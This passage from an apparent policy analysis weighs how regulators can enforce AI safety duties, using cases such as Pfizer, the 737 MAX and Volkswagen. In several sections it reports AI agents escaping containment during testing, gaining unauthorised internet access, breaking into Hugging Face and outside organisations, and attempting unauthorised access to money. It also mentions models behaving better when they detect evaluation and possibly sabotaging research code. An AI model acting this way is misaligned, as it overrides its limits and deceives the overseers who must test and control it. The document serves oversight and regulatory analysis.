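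| Local Law 144 | Audits from 18 of 391 employers | Narrow definition and poor detection | A broader definition and routine inspections |
| SB 53 frameworks | One public accusation, no announced action | The developer writes its own duty | Minimum standards set by the state |
| South Korea's safety duties | No fines during the grace period | Possibly no model covered, and no fines yet | A lower threshold and an end to the grace period |

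The EU's training-data summaries are missing website names that the template clearly calls for. The Commission doesn't plan to audit the content of the summaries, though it can act on complaints or on warnings from its scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company may therefore reasonably expect to avoid a penalty for a summary with little detail.

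In other cases the duty is unclear. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but AIAL could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Omitting it would be lawful if Sol were only a modest modification of Luna, but a breach if Sol counted as a separate model. A larger fine wouldn't resolve that question, though it might lead OpenAI to publish a second summary to be safe.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for safety duties, because even experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices so that the EU AI Office can see what each provider decided. The list would make companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself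 stop a provider from choosing a low standard and disclosing it.

Poor detection is hardest to fix when the developer doesn't know about the breach either. A fine for failing to report an escaped agent does little if the company never detected the escape, and it could discourage the company from looking. A duty to monitor tests and keep the logs avoids this, because an inspector can check for the logs whether or not anything has escaped. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could help when staff know something their managers haven't reported.

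New York City may soon provide a test of these explanations. Its consumer department is getting more staff and technical experts, while Local Law 144's definition and fines remain the same. If inspections lead many more employers to publish audits, poor detection was probably the main problem. The city will need to change the definition if employers instead say that their managers make the final decision and it can't prove otherwise.

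## Evidence from medicines, cars and aircraft

For decades, authorities have used both market exclusion and prosecution against makers of medicines, aircraft, cars and food. A few cases are documented well enough to compare how much each tool changed what a company did.

### Pfizer and the penalty nobody dared to use

In American health care, a conviction can lead directly to market exclusion. The federal government helps pay for a large share of the country's medicines through Medicare, mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. If a court convicts a company of a felony involving health-care fraud, the health department's inspector general must exclude it from both programmes. The exclusion lasts at least five years, or ten after a second conviction, and is permanent after a third, according to HHS OIG's *Background Information & Exclusion Authorities*.

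In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion for illegally promoting several drugs. It had marketed the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve because of safety concerns. The total included a criminal fine of $1.195 billion, then the largest in American history, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty, but Pfizer itself did not.

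This subsidiary had almost nothing to lose. Pfizer had set it up in March 2007, on the day that the company and prosecutors agreed the subsidiary would plead guilty in an earlier kickback case. Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* lists three other companies between it and Pfizer in the chain of ownership. According to BioSpace, the earlier case had ended with a $19.68 million fine and the subsidiary's permanent exclusion, so a second conviction couldn't exclude it further. Reisinger (2011) pointed out in *Feds to Expand Use of Debarment in Health Care Sector* that it did no business with the federal government anyway.

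Prosecutors accepted this arrangement because they feared that excluding Pfizer would bring down the company, according to *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* (Griffin and Segal, 2010). They had good reason to worry, because Medicare patients would have lost cover for patented drugs that no other company could sell, and thousands of innocent employees might have lost their jobs.

A company that understands this has less reason to fear exclusion. Suppose exclusion would cost it $50 billion and a fine would cost $2 billion. If it puts the chance of exclusion at 1% and of the fine at 50%, exclusion adds $500 million to the expected cost of breaking the law and the fine adds $1 billion. On Becker's model, the fine deters more even though it is much smaller.

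Levinson (2011), then the health department's inspector general, told the Senate that some drug makers might believe his office would never exclude them, and might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Pfizer, for example, was breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business while it settled charges against its subsidiary Warner-Lambert, according to the acting US attorney in Boston. In the 2004 settlement of that case, published by the Department of Justice, the inspector general's office had stated that the guilty plea did not trigger mandatory exclusion of either company.

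The government usually makes large companies sign a "corporate integrity agreement" instead of excluding them. The agreement requires internal checks and outside reviews. Pfizer signed its fourth after a later kickback settlement of $23.85 million (HHS OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*). Copeland argued in *Enforcing Integrity* that offering such agreements to repeat offenders makes them much less of a deterrent.

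The threat of exclusion still has some effect. Defence lawyers writing for Mondaq argued that it pushes drug makers to settle, even though the government hardly ever carries it out. That makes sense, because a company would pay a lot to remove even a 1% chance of losing $50 billion. But by the time a company pays more to settle, it has already broken the law. The government also routinely excludes people and businesses that patients can replace, including more than 1,000 in six months of 2025, according to Tillipman (2026).

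Levinson's office looked for penalties that wouldn't take medicines away from patients. In 2008 it excluded three executives of Purdue Frederick, which had misbranded the painkiller OxyContin, after courts convicted them under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An appeals court later agreed that the government could exclude them but found that it hadn't justified the 12-year term. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Levinson's chief counsel, Lewis Morris, suggested making a company sell the subsidiary that broke the law or give up its exclusive right to sell a drug.

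### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it grounded for 20 months.

Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required new software that compares readings from two sensors instead of relying on one, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to change some wiring and train their pilots in simulators. In January 2020, before the pandemic reduced air travel, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, mainly from compensating airlines and disrupted production.

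The criminal case concerned whether Boeing had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 prosecutors agreed to drop a conspiracy charge if Boeing kept certain promises for three years. The company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, a little over 1% of the cost of the grounding.

Two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its promise to improve its compliance programme, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because he objected to how an independent monitor would be chosen.

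The government then asked O'Connor to dismiss the case, and he did so in November 2025, under a deal in which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but concluded that he had no legal basis for refusing, FlightGlobal reported. Nobody went to prison, since a jury had acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

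As in Pfizer's case, a conviction could have put Boeing's government business at risk, according to experts cited in an earlier Fortune (2025) report. Boeing may not have been very worried about this, since it had been willing to plead guilty in 2024.

The grounding did more than the prosecution to change the aircraft, but it came only after a second fatal crash. After the first, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

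The grounding also didn't fix Boeing's factories, where workers had left out the bolts that should have held the Alaska Airlines panel in place. The FAA responded to that accident by limiting 737 production to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, according to Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes*. The limit gave Boeing a reason to improve its manufacturing, and the FAA didn't have to ground every aircraft Boeing had already sold.

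### Volkswagen's missing certificates

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads and published their results in 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults.

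A car maker needs a new certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year. In 2015 the EPA and California's air regulator refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why its earlier diesels polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. On 3 September Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests. Two weeks later, the EPA wrote in its notice of violation that the company had confessed only once it was clear that the regulators would not approve the 2016 cars without an explanation.

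The regulators could readily carry out this threat because they didn't have to prove fraud or take anyone's car away. Volkswagen lost sales every week it failed to answer. But the same certification system had approved the noncompliant cars since the 2009 model year, because Volkswagen had designed them to pass the tests. The threat worked only after outsiders had tested the cars under normal driving conditions.

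Volkswagen's criminal punishment was heavier than Boeing's but came much later than its confession. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. American judges sentenced engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years.

In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former Volkswagen managers after a four-year trial. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development until 2011, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months. The other two men received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months, according to Euronews (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion.

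The most senior executives have avoided prison so far. The court suspended the trial of Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because of his health. Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in 2023 after admitting his role. The four verdicts from 2025 were not yet final when Mexico Business News published *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*.

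### Twenty-eight years for contaminated peanuts

Stewart Parnell, president of the much smaller Peanut Corporation of America, received the harshest punishment in these industries. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from the company's products killed nine people and made hundreds ill. When Parnell heard that a shipment was waiting for salmonella results, he replied, "Just ship it." The company had shipped products before test results came back and had falsified some of the results, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*.

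In 2015 a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison, his brother to 20 and the plant's former quality control manager to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015) notes that prosecutors never charged any of them with killing or sickening anyone. They relied mainly on fraud and obstruction charges, which they could prove from emails and false certificates without tracing a particular jar of peanut butter to a particular death.

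By then the company had been gone for six years. One of the largest food recalls in American history had forced it into liquidation, according to Entrepreneur. The recall had already protected the public, so the sentence could only punish Parnell and warn others. Bill Marler, a food-safety lawyer, told KQED that the case had put "a very big chill in the boardrooms of corporate America". He may be right, but this was only his impression, and he represents victims of food poisoning.

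### Studies of corporate crime

Four famous cases can't show what usually works, because companies that obeyed the law for fear of punishment never made the news. Researchers have tried to measure deterrence across many companies, with modest success.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate crime and averaged the results for each type of measure. Some studies compared offenders with and without a measure, and the review gives the difference in standard deviations. Others reported a correlation, for example between the size of penalties and later offending. The two scales aren't comparable, so the table lists them separately. The table covers offending by companies, in studies that looked at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less crime.

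| Measure | Scale | Results averaged | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference | 5 | 0.02 | Just short |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
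| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Combining measures had the most consistent effect, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages across the whole review, and four were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Less rigorous studies tended to find larger effects.

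A shorter analysis by the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies and again found a consistent effect only for combined measures, among both individuals and companies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did so only in some kinds of study. The team recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other measures.

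These results don't prove that punishing companies is ineffective. The estimate for punitive sanctions is 0.20, but the true effect could be anywhere from −1.10 to 1.50, which is consistent with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. The inspection results are hard to interpret because regulators inspect the companies they already suspect, and inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. More inspections can therefore go with more recorded crime even if they prevent some. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), an essay published alongside the analysis, praised the team's diligence but acknowledged the limits of the studies it had to work with.

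Random selection avoids much of the problem with inspections. California's workplace safety agency inspects some companies at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies it hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies. Johnson (2020) found that a single press release about a company's safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

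### Certainty and severity

Research on street crime is much better, and it consistently favours catching more offenders over punishing them harder. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concluded that what deters people is the certainty of getting caught, not the severity of what follows. He picked out five convincing studies of prison as a deterrent:

- People who owed court fines often paid when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
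- Californians with two serious convictions, for whom a third could mean 25 years or more, had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Two studies found no convincing fall in crime when teenagers became old enough for adult courts and their harsher sentences.

Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns to longer sentences. The threat of the first few weeks in prison deters strongly, but adding years to an already long sentence deters very little. Tyler's more recent review (2024) also ranks certainty first, then speed, then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, partly because few researchers have measured its effect.

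Managers might respond more to severe penalties than burglars do, because they have more time to calculate and more to lose. But they also have more to lose from being caught. Nagin suggests that the shame and lost standing that follow an arrest may explain much of why a higher chance of being caught deters people, and an executive could lose a career before any trial. On this evidence, doubling the chance that someone discovers a falsified safety test would probably deter more managers than raising the maximum sentence from 10 to 20 years.

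### What carries over to AI

A ban on a single AI model should be easier to carry out than Pfizer's exclusion, because customers can often switch to another developer's model within days, while a patient may have no substitute for a patented drug. The FAA similarly grounded only one type of aircraft, and Boeing went on selling others. An order against everything a developer sells would be much harder to use, because there are only a few frontier developers, and a government that relies on one of them for its own cybersecurity might hesitate as the prosecutors did over Pfizer.

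Having so few companies also makes it cheaper to catch violations reliably. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, and an AI regulator could do the same at each large developer for far less than Boeing paid in one of its settlements. However, there will never be enough AI developers for researchers to compare 409 inspected companies with 409 others.

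AI products change too quickly for some older methods to work well. A 20-month grounding would outlast most models, and a developer with a replacement almost ready might not mind losing the old one much. Volkswagen's case suggests that an authority has more leverage over the next release. The closest equivalent for AI so far is the set of promises about future models that Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June.

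Volkswagen's fraud also shows that test results can be misleading. Its engineers had to write software that recognised the laboratory, but an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being evaluated without anyone having designed it to, and may then behave better than it would with real customers. A regulator would need an equivalent of the road tests, such as monitoring how the model behaves in ordinary use.

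The older cases are least helpful for harm that arises before a sale. Planes and contaminated peanuts mostly harm people after leaving the factory, so a rule about products covers most of the danger, but it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The closest precedent is the FAA's limit on Boeing's production, which restricted work inside the factory until the company could show that it had improved. A similar order could stop a developer from running dangerous tests until it had shown that it could contain them. But the FAA could impose its limit because Boeing needs the agency's approval to build aircraft, and developers don't need anyone's approval to train a model.

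## Which tool reaches which conduct

An authority has much less leverage over a laboratory with nothing to sell, or a developer in another country, than the FAA had over Boeing.

The table rates the four tools on seven cases, assuming a legislature has already written a clear duty for each. A poor rating therefore reflects a weakness in the tool, not a gap in today's law.

| Case | Market exclusion | Service denial | Fines | Prosecution |
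|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in internal testing | Weak: nothing is on sale | Strong if the developer rents its computing power | Good | Hard without proof of what managers knew |
| Release without a required evaluation | Strong | Works, but harsh | Good if the fine exceeds the gain | Good if someone knowingly skipped it |
| Lying to a regulator | Good only if the regulator has an approval to withhold | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
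| Publishing model weights from abroad | Weak after the first downloads | Some effect before training | Weak without local assets | Weak unless someone travels |
| Foreign company with no local assets | Strong against paid services | Depends on who its suppliers are | Weak | Weak unless someone travels |
| Start-up near insolvency | Strong | Strong | Weak | Good against managers |
| Government laboratory | None if it sells nothing | Only through its budget | Weak | Possible against individuals |

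Service denial works well against accidents during testing only if the developer rents its computing power. A developer with its own data centres would be little affected until it needed more chips.

Any of the tools can be used against a developer that releases a model without a required evaluation, but they differ in speed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. An authority with the power to suspend the models could have kept them off the market until OpenAI published the assessments. California can only sue, and the models can stay on sale during the case.

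Criminal prosecution works best against lying. A lie is told by a particular person and usually recorded in a document, so the prosecutor doesn't have to explain to a jury how the model works.

Published weights are the hardest case. A government can forbid local companies to offer the model, and they will mostly obey, but a person planning a biological weapon won't. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but other copies will remain. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, people spread it through a file-sharing network with no central host. Export law hasn't closed this gap either. The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), but it exempted published weights.

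How well service denial works against a foreign company without local assets depends on which government uses it. The United States can cut off the company's access to Nvidia's chips, while Italy controls little that the company needs.

A fine won't deter a start-up near insolvency, because the company has too little money to pay it (the judgment-proof problem). Under American bankruptcy law, a regulator can generally keep enforcing an order to stop dangerous conduct while a company is in bankruptcy, but it can't collect a money penalty outside the bankruptcy process. The order should also bind whoever buys the model, since the weights may be the company's most valuable remaining asset.

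Fining a government laboratory mostly moves public money from one account to another, and the government may be immune from the fine anyway. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't collect punitive fines from the federal government for past pollution at a uranium-processing plant. Individual employees are easier to hold liable. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian Army engineers of mishandling hazardous waste while developing chemical weapons in Maryland, and an appeals court rejected their claim that federal employment made them immune. But the government has to be willing to prosecute its own staff, possibly over secret work.

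### Is market exclusion enough?

The argument that it is enough goes like this:

1. Developers need the market.
2. The regulator controls entry to the market.
3. The danger arises only after entry.
4. So a regulator can prevent the danger by refusing entry to unsafe models.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that the danger can arise before a model enters the market. The trouble started before the hacking test. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an agent got unauthorised internet access on 26 May. OpenAI was training research models that it didn't intend to release. So even a rule requiring approval before the company used a finished model would have applied too late to stop the first escapes.

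Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Its models broke into outside organisations as early as April, and one tried to access money without permission, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these cases only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs.

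Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that even without an escape, a dishonest employee could misuse a model version that lacks safeguards, and a model could quietly sabotage the code researchers use to study its successors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

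Exclusion could also reach careless testing if the regulator licensed the company as well as the product. A developer that tested models carelessly would then lose the right to sell anything, including safe models. This is roughly how the FAA could limit work in Boeing's factories. But exclusion would then be a penalty for earlier conduct, so the regulator would have to find out about the careless test, just as it would before imposing a fine. The threat would also work only if the developer needed the market and the regulator controlled it.

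The largest developers need the market for now, because revenue from customers pays for their chips. A government laboratory doesn't, and neither does a company that can profit from a model without selling it. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and a fund could keep its best model for trading. Internal use is also becoming more valuable to ordinary developers. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A company that expected its model to greatly speed up its research might accept a year without sales if investors would cover its costs.

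A regulator's control over entry depends mostly on how the developer supplies the model. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" for the model's limited launch in June. Hashim called this a licensing regime, although the government had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. So a government can tightly control a domestic developer's hosted model even without a licensing statute. It can't control published weights this way, or foreign services that people can reach through a VPN.

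### Is criminal law enough?

The parallel argument for criminal law also depends on three premises: the people who decide are within the state's reach and fear prison, the state can prove what they did, and the threat deters them before the harm occurs.

Most senior managers at American developers can be tried in American courts and would surely want to avoid prison. But some people take the risk because they think their project is too important to stop, because they believe a rival would do something worse, or because they expect never to get caught. A minister who orders a secret military project may control the prosecutors who would have to bring the case.

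The second premise holds best for lies and defied orders, and worst for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also produce a dangerous model without anyone making a decision that looks criminal.

The threat of prison can improve the choices people make beforehand, such as whether to pay for better monitoring. It can't prevent mistakes by people who are trying to be careful. It also can't stop a model that is already running, because the agents can keep working after police arrest the chief executive.

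This last weakness concerns incapacitation, which means making an offender unable to repeat the conduct. Prison incapacitates a manager but not the company, which can appoint another manager. Disqualification of a director, which a court can impose for up to 15 years in Britain, has the same limitation. Market exclusion stops a company from selling but not from training. Service denial can stop it from training if it has no other source of computing power.

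For AI, the most direct form of incapacitation is to lock away or delete the model. OpenAI itself quarantined the weights of its research prototype after the break-in, and an authority could order a developer to do the same. A partial precedent dates from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Deletion would work well in an internal testing case, where the developer holds every copy, but badly once anyone has stolen or published the weights.

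### What each tool needs from the state

| Tool | Evidence | Speed | Technical staff | If the state is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer supplies it | Weeks or months for each model | Many evaluators | People wait for a useful model, or a dangerous one gets in |
| Emergency withdrawal | Enough to show a serious risk | Hours or days | A few experts available at once | Customers lose a service, usually temporarily |
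| Service denial | Who is really using the chips or account | Hours for cloud accounts, months for chips | Investigators and hardware specialists | Bystanders lose services too |
| Fines | A breach, usually on the balance of probabilities | Months or years | Auditors and lawyers | The state can repay the money |
| Prosecution | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Years | Investigators who can reconstruct decisions | Nobody can give back years in prison |

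A small country could probably enforce requirements through fines, because it can wait for others to discover a breach and then hire experts for that case. Approving models before release is much more demanding, because the authority needs good evaluators all the time. If it has too few, it must either delay releases or approve models it hasn't properly checked.

Service denial takes more than a supplier cutting off a buyer. Chip controls, for example, depend on the state being able to check how a buyer uses the chips after the sale, notice when someone diverts them through another country, and stop restricted companies from getting the same computing power in the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls provide none of these abilities. The state has to add inspectors or tracking technology.

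A mistaken fine is the easiest penalty to reverse. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, a court cancelled the fine in 2022, and the Commission returned the money. A mistaken emergency order against a model is harder to compensate for, since the developer may lose customers permanently. Even so, a government should accept more mistakes with emergency orders than in criminal cases. It would be reasonable to suspend a model for two weeks on a 20% chance that it was very dangerous, though a 20% chance of guilt would be far too low to justify imprisoning its maker.

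### A product that millions of people use

A threat to exclude a product is credible only if the government would carry it out. Patients needed Pfizer's drugs, so prosecutors wouldn't risk having the company excluded. A widely used AI model could gain the same protection.

TikTok shows how strong this protection can be. In 2024 Congress judged the video app a danger to national security and passed a law that would ban it in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but TikTok went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for a year while his administration arranged a deal.

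The government issued its June order against Fable 5 three days after the launch, when hardly anyone could have come to depend on the model, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The same order would have been much harder to give a year later if hospitals and banks had relied on it.

An authority should act early if it can, and it should have options short of a total ban, such as stopping new customers from joining, switching off only the dangerous capability, or returning everyone to the previous version. Businesses could help by keeping a second supplier ready. A sudden withdrawal would still do damage, but these measures could reduce it enough for a government to go through with the withdrawal.

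### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators have long argued about whether to persuade companies or punish them. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed doing both, starting with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most enforcement should happen at the bottom.

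The regulator plays tit for tat. It cooperates with a company until the company cheats, then gets tough, and forgives the company once it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this would work for very different companies. A responsible company resents being treated as a crook and may stop volunteering information, while one that cares only about money will exploit a regulator that never punishes. They cite an American official who had enforced price controls during the Second World War and judged that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey if the threat to the 5% was credible.

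Intermediate sanctions are important because a regulator that can only close a business will rarely dare to do so. They also discourage delay. A company saves money each month it spends negotiating, but stalling stops being worthwhile if the penalty also grows each month.

Ayres and Braithwaite rank loss of a licence above criminal prosecution, partly because they wanted a way to stop companies from operating when no penalty would change their behaviour. Regulators told them that some nursing home owners had let the government close their homes rather than obey it. The order may need to change for AI, because suspending one model for a week is milder than putting its maker on trial, while banning everything the company sells is harsher than most criminal fines.

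*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main criticisms of starting with persuasion and escalating only if it fails. The most serious for AI is that a regulator facing a catastrophic risk may have to use its severest sanctions immediately. Persuasion would be the wrong first step, for example, if a model were copying itself onto other companies' servers. It also wastes time when analysis shows that a particular group of firms ignores advice.

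Tit for tat has also been criticised as unfair, because the penalty depends on how cooperative a company is. A company that causes serious harm and apologises may be punished less than one that commits a minor breach and argues. Close cooperation can also lead to capture, where the regulator adopts the industry's point of view. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role to prevent this, and Braithwaite still treats third parties as essential in *Responsive regulation*. The Midas Project already does some of the work of such a group without a formal role.

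The pyramid also works best when one regulator deals with the same company repeatedly. Frontier developers are few and permanent enough for that. But OpenAI has been dealing with the AI Office, several federal agencies and more than a dozen state attorneys general, who may want different things. Baldwin and Black call this interference "white noise". A company can't easily tell whether cooperating with one authority will count with the others.

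In an ordinary case, the tools could follow one another. Suppose a developer misses the deadline for a required safety evaluation. The regulator phones first, then sends a formal request, to which a false answer is a crime. After two weeks it starts fining the developer daily, and after four it suspends the model. If managers defy the suspension, prosecutors charge them, and the cloud company closes the developer's account. Most developers would give in long before that, but the prospect of each later step makes them take the earlier ones more seriously.

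In an emergency, the regulator would need to start differently, by suspending the model or the test at once for a short fixed period. It would then relax the order as the developer produced evidence. Baldwin and Black warn that punishment can make it hard to return to persuasion because it damages trust. A temporary order that doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing should do less damage.

### Restricting trade with countries that don't regulate AI

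A country that excludes unsafe models protects only its own market, and a developer can move to a country with weaker rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that countries exclude such models jointly. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

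One version of the standards would require licences for large training projects, the firms that run them and data centres. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. The proposal therefore uses service denial within countries as well as between them, and its licences would cover a model during training.

Trager and colleagues would let the organisation make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries usually hesitate to punish one another because each hopes another will bear the cost. This condition would make enforcement automatic, and countries would have to act together to avoid it. But if one or two very large markets left, others might follow.

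Related proposals focus on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would keep large quantities of advanced chips from states that didn't meet international safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require AI chip sales to non-members to be refused by default and would halt chip production at any factory where tracking wasn't possible.

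The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty's trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it fully complied with the treaty. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009.

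Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits the threat of trade sanctions with discouraging countries from staying out of the ozone treaty. The threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without the trade bans, production would have moved to non-members, and members would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. Brack, who studied the trade measures, found that the negotiators disagreed about whether the main aim was to attract members or to stop industry from moving. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, which made the threat fairer.

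Trager and colleagues' import ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on chemicals. Customs officers can test a canister for a banned chemical, but it is much harder to tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a pump or write its software. The Montreal Protocol had a similar category, goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, and members were supposed to consider restricting these goods. According to Barrett, they never restricted them and never needed to. An AI agreement might have to rely on this kind of restriction. A ban on direct access to uncertified models would be easier to enforce.

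Certifying countries also requires agreement on what they should regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most of the jurisdictions it studied covered similar subjects but differed in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea used a numerical threshold to help decide which models their rules covered.

### Trade law and American retaliation

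World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily and no less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought the restrictions they proposed would probably comply with these rules if the restrictions reduced the risk and followed an international standard. Barrett was less confident about the ozone treaty's sanctions. He thought they clearly discriminated, though no country had challenged them.

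Certifying whole countries makes the legal problem harder. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body objected to an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. The ban excluded even shrimp caught using the approved method if the boat's country wasn't certified. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint. The United States won a later ruling after making its scheme more flexible, so an AI agreement should probably let individual developers qualify.

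Countries can also invoke national security, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether the required circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations, existed. These limits are weaker in practice because a country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

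American retaliation is a more immediate obstacle. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he disliked and to restrict their access to American chips. In December his trade office threatened European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among them. A government that excluded an American model might therefore lose access to the chips it needs to run other models.

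Acting together would help, because the United States would lose more by punishing 30 countries than by punishing one. But each country would still give up just as much by doing without the best models. Most countries also have no frontier developer of their own to protect, so they lack the selfish motive that made the ozone sanctions credible.

### Extradition and treaties on crime

Prosecuting someone who is abroad usually requires extradition. Most treaties allow it only if the conduct is a serious crime in both countries, so a country that made reckless AI testing a crime usually couldn't have a suspect extradited from one that hadn't. Many countries, including Germany in most cases, also refuse to hand over their own citizens.

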